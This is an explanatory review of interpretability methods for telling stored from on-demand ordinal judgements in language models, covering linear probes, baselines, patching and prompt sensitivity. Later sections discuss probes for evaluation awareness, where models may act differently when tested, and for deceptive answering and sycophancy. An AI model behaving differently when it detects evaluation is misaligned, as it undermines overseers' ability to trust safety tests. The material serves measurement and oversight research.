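# Stored and on-demand ordinal judgements in language models

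## What it means for a judgement to be stored or computed

An ordinal judgement places things in order or on a graded scale. Examples include comparisons, rankings and ratings out of ten. A language model makes an ordinal judgement when it answers the question "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" The Danube runs for roughly 2,850 kilometres and the Rhine for about 1,230, so the correct answer is the Danube. The answer alone does not show how the model reached it, and the possible methods differ in how well they work for other rivers.

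Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models this question and thousands like it. Each comparison has one objectively right answer. For most of the pairs, hardly any web page compares the two directly, so a model has little chance to repeat a sentence from its training text.

The most obvious method is to recall each river's length and then compare the two numbers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, treat this as the correct method. It works for any pair whose values the model has learned.

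A model could also compare two rivers without using explicit numbers. If training has arranged rivers along an internal scale of length, the model only has to detect which one is further along it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) describes such scales for attributes like year of birth. The researchers found directions in the models' internal activity that predict the number a model will state, and when they shifted the activity along one of these directions, the stated number changed correspondingly. They left open whether models use these scales for comparisons, such as whether Albert Einstein or Karl Popper was born earlier.

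A model might also answer without using length at all, by picking the more famous name. This often works because large things tend to attract attention. Chan and colleagues counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of openly published models, and found a correlation of 0.62 between mentions and land area (both on logarithmic scales). The rule fails for France and Brazil, since France has about 211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million, but Brazil is some fifteen times larger. A model might also pick whichever name comes first, which gives the right answer for "the Danube or the Rhine" and the wrong one for "the Rhine or the Danube". Fame and order of mention are surface features, meaning cues in the wording, order, length or familiarity of the input that correlate with the property judged but are not that property.

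### How a model processes a question

A model receives text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), for example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into the tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

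Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write this as a sum:

output = input + attention + feed-forward

The attention term brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The feed-forward term then transforms the token's own updated hidden state. After the last layer, the final token's hidden state determines which token the model is likely to produce next. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt (the text that the user supplies).

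In a language model with one-directional attention, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model cannot go back and revise an earlier hidden state. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 such models reading-comprehension tests with four answer options, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with the passage first and 55 per cent with it last. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage at all. The hidden states of the options were computed before the passage, so they could contain no information about it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8 points. Models of an older type that read in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders.

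A question can therefore affect the hidden states of the items it concerns only if it comes before them. The hidden states at "Danube" may reflect that the question is about length in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?", but not in "The Danube and the Rhine: which is longer?", where the question comes after the names. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a related effect in a model that answers questions about pictures. When the question came after the picture, cutting the direct link from the answer to the question lowered accuracy by about 6 points. When the question came first, that cut had no effect, but cutting the link from the answer to the picture lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

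### Two senses of "stored"

The claim that a model has stored the length of the Danube can mean that the fact is in the weights, where it stays from one conversation to the next, or that the length is present in the hidden states when the model processes the word "Danube". "Stored" is an awkward word for the second case, because a model computes every hidden state afresh from its input text.

A model does not retrieve a stored fact from a single location in its weights. *Dissecting Recall* found that the lists of numbers for a name's tokens, before any layer has acted on them, encode few attributes of the person compared with the hidden states at higher layers. Hochman and colleagues studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in two models with 8 billion weights each. For most of the facts they tested, several layers had to act on the name before the answer became available.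 Those layers were often not adjacent, and for most facts at least one alternative set of layers was also sufficient.

An experiment can test whether a model computes a value by default or only when the prompt requires it. A stored representation, in this sense, is a value that researchers find in the hidden states whether or not the prompt requires it. On-demand computation means working out a value or an order because the prompt requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) draws the same distinction for puzzles where objects move between boxes. A model might keep track of where every object is, or work out the contents of only the box in the question.

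There is good evidence that models compute some values by default. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes (simple predictors that read a property out of hidden states) to recover the location of places and the dates of people and works. They ran each name through Llama-2 models, first by itself and then after a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" the place. Adding the question made little or no difference. They suggest that because a model cannot predict which facts about a name will be needed later in the text, it helps to prepare for many possible continuations. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly reports that some components of the models it examined extract attributes of a subject regardless of which attribute the prompt is about.

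Models form other representations only where they need them. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave models series of worked examples, such as words followed by their antonyms. Researchers could identify the task from hidden states throughout the text. They also looked for hidden states that could make the model perform the task in a new prompt without examples, and these formed mainly at the colon token just before an answer. So a model may hold some information about a task continuously and form other information only just before it answers.

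Default values also depend on the surrounding text. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, putting ten random tokens in front of a name made its location or date noticeably harder to read. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, though this mostly affects information relevant to the conversation.

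A model might compute the length of every river by default and still have to compare two rivers on demand. The 999 rivers in Lehmann and colleagues' data form 498,501 possible pairs, far too many for a model to have learned the order of each pair separately from text. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) therefore looks for the recalled value at the token that names each entity, and for the winner of the comparison at the last token of the question.

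### The same contrast in human language

Linguists argued about storage and computation long before language models existed. Their question is which expressions speakers retrieve whole from memory and which they assemble by rule. A child who learns the invented word "wug" and then says "wugs" has computed the plural. Early accounts held that speakers store only irregular forms such as "went". Later evidence suggests that they also store common phrases that they could perfectly well assemble. Speakers shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in "I don't go", for example, which would be odd if they built both phrases from the same parts. (Psychologists have a related debate about preferences, which people sometimes construct only when asked.)

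Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, brought the debate to language models. They trained a classifier to recognise the hidden state of "up" as an ordinary preposition, then applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In all four text models they tested, "up" looked less like the preposition as the phrase became more frequent and as "up" became more predictable after the verb. When they also trained the classifier on words such as "cup", they found the same effect of frequency but mixed results for predictability. Because the change was gradual, they conclude that stored and computed phrases may be two ends of a continuum.

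The study covers one construction in one language. It measures how far a hidden state has drifted from the preposition, and retrieval as a unit is inferred from that distance rather than measured directly. The idea of a continuum is still useful for ordinal judgements, because a model may have seen some comparisons so often in training that it needs to compute very little, and may never have seen others.

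### Whether the answer depends on the value

Finding a value in the hidden states does not settle whether the model uses it. Two questions need separate answers: is the value present before the question, and does the answer depend on that value or on something that merely correlates with it? Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, draws a similar line in a study of how models represent options they do not choose, and argues that readable content, the process that produces it and its influence on the choice each need their own evidence. All four combinations of answers are possible:

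- The value is present beforehand and the answer depends on it. Dates and places are the best candidates. Besides reading them from names alone, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units that track place or time and intervened on them, which they take as strong evidence that the model uses this information.
- The value is present but the answer does not depend on it. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) concerns which words in a sentence a speaker would stress. A probe on one model's hidden states scored 66.7 per cent on a task with three levels of emphasis, yet the same model, when prompted, did not report the information that the probe had found. The comparison is not entirely even, because the probe and the prompt make different use of labelled examples.
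- The value is absent beforehand and the answer depends on it once the model has worked it out. "Which is larger, 17 × 24 or 19 × 21?" is a simple case. A model has no reason to hold either product before the question, but if it multiplies correctly it will find that 408 exceeds 399.
- The value is absent and the answer rests on something else. Chan and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text that was too little for them to learn the areas of most countries. Asked which of two countries was larger, the models first favoured the name they had seen more often and then settled into choosing by position. (The researchers inferred this from the models' choices and did not search the hidden states for areas.)

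The multiplication case shows that on-demand computation can be perfectly accurate, so accuracy is not evidence that a judgement was stored, and computing a judgement on demand does not make it a guess. On-demand computation does raise a difficulty when the thing being judged is supposed to exist before the question is asked. In *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), models rated states such as their own happiness from 0 to 9. The ratings tracked the probed state after the question much better than the state before it, and the question itself had shifted that state.

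It is also hard to establish whether a hidden state contains a given piece of information. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that a standard probe can miss a digit that is demonstrably in the hidden state. It also warns that a probe that seems to read a computed result may be reading the inputs to the computation.

A model that chooses by order of mention, a surface feature of the text, must still represent that order internally. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes how. When a text states several facts and a question then asks about one of them, the hidden state at the end of the question encodes whether that fact came first or second. This encoding is similar across texts, and it flips when the researchers reverse the order of the facts. Chan and colleagues suggest that models might represent fame in a similar way, but they have not tested this.

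A hidden state can predict a model's answer, and even cause it, without representing the property the question asks about. It is a stronger claim that the model has a dedicated representation of that property. This means that part of the hidden state tracks the property itself, not just its correlates, and that the model uses this part to judge the property. A dedicated representation of river length would have to place a long, obscure river above a short, famous one, and altering it would have to change which river the model names as longer.

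## Experiments that tell the two apart

### Linear probes

Most of the evidence about stored values comes from linear probes. To find out whether a model represents the populations of cities, a researcher runs a few thousand city names through it and saves the hidden state at the last token of each name, at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

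estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to the true populations of some of the cities, then checks the estimates for the rest. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the estimate rises as a hidden state moves in that direction. To rank two cities, the researcher compares their estimates.

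For a yes-or-no property, the probe gives each item a score. Researchers often report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" item gets a higher score than a random "no" item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

If a probe can predict population for cities it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about population itself or a correlate such as fame. The model may or may not use that information.

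### An invented example

Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs of cities, the more famous city is also the larger, and that a model's hidden states encode fame but not population. If the model always picks the more famous city, it will get 80 pairs right. A probe trained to predict population will rely on fame, the best predictor available, and will also get 80 right. Both scores come from fame, though their agreement could be mistaken for good evidence that the model has stored populations.

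The researcher can expose this reliance on fame with a second set of pairs in which the more famous city is larger only half the time. On these pairs, the model and the probe both fall to chance accuracy, 50%.

Real models probably combine knowledge and shortcuts. Suppose a model knows which city is larger in a share k of the pairs and follows fame in the rest. If fame points to the right city in a share f of the pairs, and does so equally often whether or not the model knows the answer, then:

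expected accuracy = k + (1 − k) × f

| Model | Fame right in 80 of 100 pairs | Fame right in 50 | Fame right in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fame alone | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Knows half the pairs, follows fame in the rest | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| Knows every pair | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model with complete information about population scores only 20 points higher than a model with none on the first set, but 100 points higher on the third. The formula also gives an estimate of k, because accuracy falls by 0.3 × (1 − k) from the first set to the second. A fall of 15 points gives k = 0.5, which means that the model has the information for half the pairs.

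The assumption behind the formula is doubtful because models tend to know more about famous places. Balancing for fame also leaves other cues, such as whether a city is a capital.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it has memorised the answers for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model that reads text in both directions, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one wherever that word appeared. ELMo's hidden states cannot encode labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure they proposed is selectivity:

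selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any labelling, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo.

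Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognise individual words more easily in the first layer, which would explain the higher accuracy there.

Control tasks matter most when the same items appear in both training and test data. If every test city is new to the probe, the probe cannot predict the random population that the researcher gave that city, so its control score will be near chance. In the invented example, a probe that reads only fame would score 80 on the real labels and about 50 on random ones, giving it a selectivity of 30 points with no access to population. High selectivity is therefore evidence against memorisation, but the probe may still be reading a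 correlate such as fame.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies another weakness in the method. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, learned randomly assigned part-of-speech labels with 74.48 per cent accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other evidence suggested the opposite. They concluded that using random labels does not guarantee that the probe alone did the learning.

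Researchers can also design the random labels to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

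### Baselines that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that learns from the same labels as the probe but has no access to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, scales down the counts of words that occur in most prompts, and learns one weight per word. It differs from a linear probe only in its input.

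*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows why random labels alone are too weak a control. A probe trained to sort texts into ten emotions, where guessing would score 10 per cent, scored 63.6 per cent. That was 53 points more than a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 10.6 per cent. But a classifier that saw only word counts scored 54.6 per cent, so most of the first probe's accuracy was possible without the model's hidden states, which added 9 points.

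*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a rule. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common label. It measures the evidence by the probe's lead over the stronger baseline.

The lead of probes over text-only classifiers varies a good deal by model and by property. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for responses that flatter the user or give in to them beat a text-only classifier by 0.01 to 0.03 AUC for a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. The gap was wider for positive and negative sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where the method that used hidden states reached 0.97 and the text-only classifier 0.83. Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly because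 the meaning depends on how the words combine.

The baseline also needs enough training data. In the same work, a text-only classifier for toxic language scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Comparing the hidden states with the weaker version would make them look more informative than they are.

Word counts are of little use as a baseline when the input is just a city's name, because a classifier learns nothing about "Porto" from the word "Lyon". A better baseline for such inputs would predict population from how often each name appears in the training text. A baseline that performs well does not prove that the model lacks a representation of the property, since the text may make the property obvious enough for both the model and the classifier to detect.

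### Test sets with misleading cues

A harder test uses items whose surface features suggest the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, ran such a test on possible requests to an AI assistant. They sorted the requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether the request would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. These properties are categories, but the design would also work for ordered scales.

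The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token before the model starts to answer. They then tested the probes on 920 ordinary requests and 220 deceptive ones. One deceptive request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The report's title suggests that the model must look up live stock levels, but the answer is already in the request.

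A prediction counted as correct only if all three properties were right, so random guessing would score 12.5 per cent. The ranges in the table cover four models for the probes and three types of classifier for the text-only baselines.

| Test set | Probes | Text-only baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.50–94.78% | 83.26–85.98% |
| 220 deceptive requests | 58.18–62.27% | 35.91–38.64% |

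The probes beat the best baseline by about 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by 19.55 to 23.64 points on deceptive ones. This is good evidence that the probes use something beyond the cues the baselines rely on. It also shows that ordinary test sets can hide the difference between a probe that detects the property and a classifier that detects its correlates.

But the probes also lost more than 30 points on the deceptive set. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the misleading property itself was 97.26 per cent when that property was changing something in the world, 72.73 per cent when it was outside information, and 67.14 per cent when it was processing. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the last two probes seem to depend partly on the same cues.

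Choo and colleagues also explained the categories to the models, gave them four worked examples, and asked them to classify the 920 ordinary requests in words. The models scored between 54.35 and 69.46 per cent, 25.33 to 38.15 percentage points below their probes. In Llama, the probe was right and the model's own answer wrong for 29.6 per cent of the requests, while the reverse was true for 3.6 per cent.

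This gap does not show that the models knew the answers and failed to report them. The probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the prompt contained only four examples. Some categories follow rules that a model could not infer, such as treating "find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing even if the user plans to book, although the prompt did state this rule. The researchers did not alter the hidden states, so they could not tell whether the models use this information to choose tools. Language models wrote and screened the deceptive requests, so those requests may have peculiarities of their own.

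### Reading hidden states with and without the question

Probing the same item in different contexts can help distinguish stored representations from on-demand computation. If a probe recovers a city's population equally well from the bare name and from the name after a question about population, the question did not cause the model to compute it. If the probe recovers the population only after the question, the model probably computes it on demand. Gurnee and Tegmark found the first result for places and dates, where questions hardly changed the probe's readings.

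Any added text can change a hidden state, which complicates the comparison. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are. They fed in each word by itself, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and inside 50 ordinary sentences, whose hidden states they averaged. Both kinds of context made every property easier to read than the bare word did. The ordinary sentences helped more than the question.

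A researcher who had compared only the bare word with the question might have concluded that the question prompts the model to work out these properties. The ordinary sentences ask for nothing and had a larger effect, so a better explanation is that models process words more fully in context. (Averaging over 50 sentences may also reduce noise.)

A careful test of on-demand computation would therefore need at least three versions of each prompt. The name would follow a neutral sentence in the first, a question about an unrelated property such as climate in the second, and a question about population in the third. Only an improvement specific to the third version would suggest that the model computes population in response to the question. The question has to come before the name because otherwise it cannot affect the name's hidden state.

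Self-reports require a further comparison, between readings taken before and after a rating question, which the section on models rating their own states covers.

### Why a successful probe does not establish a dedicated representation

Even a probe that beats its baselines may detect information that the model never uses. An example came out of a 2024 discussion among interpretability researchers about the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

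Suppose some statements begin with "Alice:" and others with "Bob:", and some contain "not". The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" is true for Alice's statements without "not" and for Bob's statements with it. A model has no obvious reason to keep track of this. Yet linear probes on Llama-2-13B could read this combination and several equally arbitrary ones with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

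This is surprising because representing the two properties does not by itself make their XOR linearly decodable. If the four combinations of speaker and "not" form the corners of a square, the two corners where the XOR is true are diagonally opposite. No straight line separates them from the other two, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right. It can get all four right only if the hidden states also vary in a direction outside the plane of the square.

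Participants disagreed about where that direction comes from. A model might compute many combinations early on because any of them could be useful later. The XOR might also be a by-product of other computations that respond to both properties. One researcher who tried a similar test on another model reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, which a probe can score on evenly balanced data without any XOR direction.

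The same thing could happen with comparisons. Suppose a hidden state encodes whether the first city is larger and whether the question asks for the smaller city. The correct answer is "the first city" when exactly one of these is true, so it is an XOR of the two. If models represent such combinations as a by-product, a probe could read the correct answer from a hidden state even if the model bases its answer on something else.

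XOR combinations can also make a probe fail on new data. Take the properties "has more than a million people" and "is outside Europe". In a data set of European cities, the second is always false, so the XOR of the two is identical to the first. A probe trained on these cities might detect either one, or a mixture. For cities outside Europe, the XOR is the opposite of having more than a million people, so a probe that detects the XOR will give wrong answers about population. In practice, probes often work on new data, which suggests that hidden states usually represent the simple properties more strongly than their XOR combinations.

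### Why a failed probe does not establish absence

A probe might fail because the researcher looked at the wrong layer. Choo and colleagues found that in Llama, which has 32 layers, the 7th was best for detecting whether a request needs processing, the 14th for whether it needs outside information, and the 16th for whether it needs changes to the world. In a Qwen model with 36 layers, the best layer for outside information was the last. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested ten models and never found the final layer to be the most selective for any property. They also found that the layers where a word's frequency was easiest to read came earlier than those for its pleasantness or concreteness. A probe at an early layer might therefore detect how common a name is and miss properties that depend on its meaning.

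The information may also be at a different token. A comparison depends on both cities, so its result cannot be present at the first city's name if the second city is named later.

Some information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In the square of Alice and Bob, for example, the four corners fully determine the XOR, but a linear probe cannot recover it from them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore pairs each linear probe with a non-linear one. Hewitt and Liang found a possible example in the task of linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically. A non-linear probe scored 92.3 per cent and a simpler one 89.0 per cent, but the non-linear probe scored even higher on random labels, at 93.0 per cent. A more flexible probe is less likely to miss information but more likely to learn the task by itself.

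Too little training data has a similar effect. The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* improved from 58.7 to 63.6 per cent as the number of examples per emotion rose from 80 to 320. A negative result is more convincing when the researcher has tried every layer and several tokens and shown that the same probe can find a property known to be present.

### Patching and steering

To learn whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change the value and see what happens to the answer. A model that answers correctly will choose Madrid for "Which city is larger, Oslo or Madrid?" and Tokyo for "Which city is larger, Tokyo or Madrid?" In a patching experiment, the researcher saves the hidden state at "Tokyo" in the second question and uses it to replace the hidden state at "Oslo" in the first. If the model no longer answers "Madrid" to the first question, the patched state contains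 something that affects the comparison.

That something need not be population, because the patch also brings over Tokyo's fame and everything else the hidden state contains about Tokyo. A more precise version changes only the part that the probe reads. Let d be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and let p be the position of each city along it. The new hidden state is then:

h_new = h_Oslo + (p_Tokyo − p_Oslo) × d

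Oslo's hidden state now has Tokyo's reading for population but is otherwise unchanged. If the model uses this reading, it should answer "Oslo". Steering applies the same test without a second prompt, by adding a chosen multiple of d to the hidden state. As the multiple grows, the model should become more likely to choose Oslo.

The researcher also has to rule out that the change simply makes Oslo more prominent, and can do this by asking the model which city is smaller. The answer should switch from "Oslo" to "Madrid" if the model now treats Oslo as the larger city, but stay "Oslo" if the name is only more prominent. A change of equal size in a random direction should have little effect on the answer to either question. The section on written numbers describes patching experiments of this kind.

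Such interventions can fail even when probes are nearly perfect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, whose probes scored at least 99.9 per cent at every layer. Changing Chameleon-7B's hidden states along one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL, neither the same kind of change nor a change along 16 directions at once had a reliable effect.

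Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe in more detail. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a sum of many features, and ranked the features by how strongly the probe responds to each one and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

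The researchers then removed features from the hidden states. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's reading much more than the model's answers. All the outputs were still valid answers, so the changes were not caused by the model breaking down.

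The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so the effect of those features is unsurprising. The model's answers depended little on many of the features that the probe weighted most heavily, which is more informative. The difference was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to choose the features, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

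Interventions also have limits. A large change can push the hidden state far outside its normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually works. An effect shows that a direction can influence the answer, but the model might normally rely on other information. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a model may have several ways of reaching the same answer, as Hochman and colleagues found for factual recall.

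An intervention is better evidence of a dedicated representation if its effect is selective. Moving a hidden state along the population direction should change the model's answers about size, whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller city, but not its answers about fame.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Each of these experiments requires choosing a prompt, and the choice can determine the result. Noël (2026) tested this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, using probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. A model with this awareness might behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which would make safety tests misleading.

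To build these probes, the researcher averages the hidden states for prompts that announce an evaluation, does the same for prompts that describe ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. The researcher then checks how well this direction separates 400 other texts. This is half-way between a probe test and a transfer test, because the researcher did not use those texts' labels to compute the direction. The model's score is the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 across all layers.

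Noël wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text that followed was identical to the byte, so only the framing could cause a difference. The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Three of the pairs share the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a monitored trial, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use:

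| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware of evaluation, while one who used the third would conclude that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation with model size, on a logarithmic scale, ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones.

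A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 texts into halves and repeated the analysis on each. The slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.776 between the halves, or 0.874 when corrected for the smaller samples. Each pair of framings therefore has its own fairly stable trend.

The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions that used the same framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. With different pairs of framings, the cosine similarity fell to 0.3749. The part the directions shared accounted for only 27.3 per cent of their variance.

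#### Separating the model from the measurement

Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to find out how much of a score reflects the model. The theory treats a score as the result of both what is being measured and the conditions of measurement. For instance, the mark on a school essay depends on the pupil, the examiner and the topic. The ranking of the pupils stays the same if some examiners are strict with everyone, but it depends on who marked the essays if examiners disagree about which pupils are better.

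Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores. The models ranked differently under each framing, and this interaction between framing and model was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between test items and model.

The theory also gives a coefficient for how reliably a design ranks the models, from 0 for no reliability to 1 for perfect reliability. With k pairs of framings and n sets of test items, it is:

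reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf / k + V_mi / n + V_r / (k × n))

V_m is the variance between models, V_mf the interaction between model and framing, V_mi the interaction between model and items, and V_r the remaining variance. A design with one pair of framings and one set of items has a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because they don't reduce V_mf, which is large. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach that standard if models differ as much as published scores imply.

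Details that published descriptions leave out had an even larger effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the same description but differed in details such as which tokens and layers they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance.

#### The surface-form control and two earlier studies

Of the 400 test texts, those labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions and those labelled as ordinary use were real requests from users. A classifier given only word counts separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, so any direction that responds to a text's format would appear to detect evaluation.

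Noël checked this using directions with no consistent connection to evaluation. The published method averages the differences between two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging them. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores. One model clearly beat this control only under the first format, and two others only under the second.

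Two published studies reached opposite conclusions about model size, and both of their correlations fall within the range that Noël obtained by changing the framing. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that evaluation awareness rises with size across 15 models, with a correlation of +0.600. Taking the best of many layers inflates every score, but correcting for this lowered the correlation only to +0.561. Noël did not have the data to apply the stricter control, which uses meaningless directions.

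Manek (2026) reported that the highest-scoring layer shifts with model size across 11 models. Noël found that the scores of neighbouring layers are too similar to support this. When he resampled the test texts, the highest-scoring layer typically moved across 26 per cent of the model's depth, and in one case across 83 per cent. This method therefore cannot establish whether the shift is real.

Noël's 0.8 per cent comes from only four models in one family, and the 36 pairs were deliberately designed rather than sampled from the prompts that researchers normally write. In a later test on four OLMo-2 models, the model's share of the variance was 13.1 per cent. The correlation with size could still be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the framing, and the interaction between framing and model was still larger than the differences between models. The study does not test whether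 models represent being evaluated, since Noël did not alter their hidden states to see whether their behaviour changed.

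## Comparing rivers, cities and people: known values and surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues asked models about rivers and other items to find out whether the models use the numbers they have learned when comparing two things.

The researchers took data on ten attributes from Wikidata, a free database of facts: atomic numbers of elements, heights of buildings, populations of cities and countries, elevations of mountains, hotness of chilli peppers, social media followings of people, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums and student numbers of universities. Most sets contain about 1,000 well-known items, but there are only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers. To get both close and easy comparisons, they sorted each set by value, cut it in half, and paired every item with one random partner from each half.

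The ten models come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 1 and 32 billion weights. The researchers gave each model every pair in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for each item's value, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres. They worded this request in three ways and kept the model's most confident answer.

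### Three measures of performance

The study reports three percentages for each model:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model chooses the right item.
- Numerical accuracy is the share in which the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order.
- Internal consistency is the share in which the model's choice agrees with the order of its own numbers.

Suppose a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 kilometres and the Rhine's as 1,230, then answers "the Rhine" when asked which is longer. The pair counts towards numerical accuracy, because the numbers put the rivers in the right order, but not towards pairwise accuracy or internal consistency. Less exact numbers, such as 2,500 and 1,000, would also count towards numerical accuracy.

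A model's pairwise choice is consistent with its numbers when both are right or both are wrong. A model with 80 per cent numerical accuracy and 60 per cent pairwise accuracy could therefore have an internal consistency between 40 and 80 per cent. If its errors on the two tasks were unrelated, the figure would be 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

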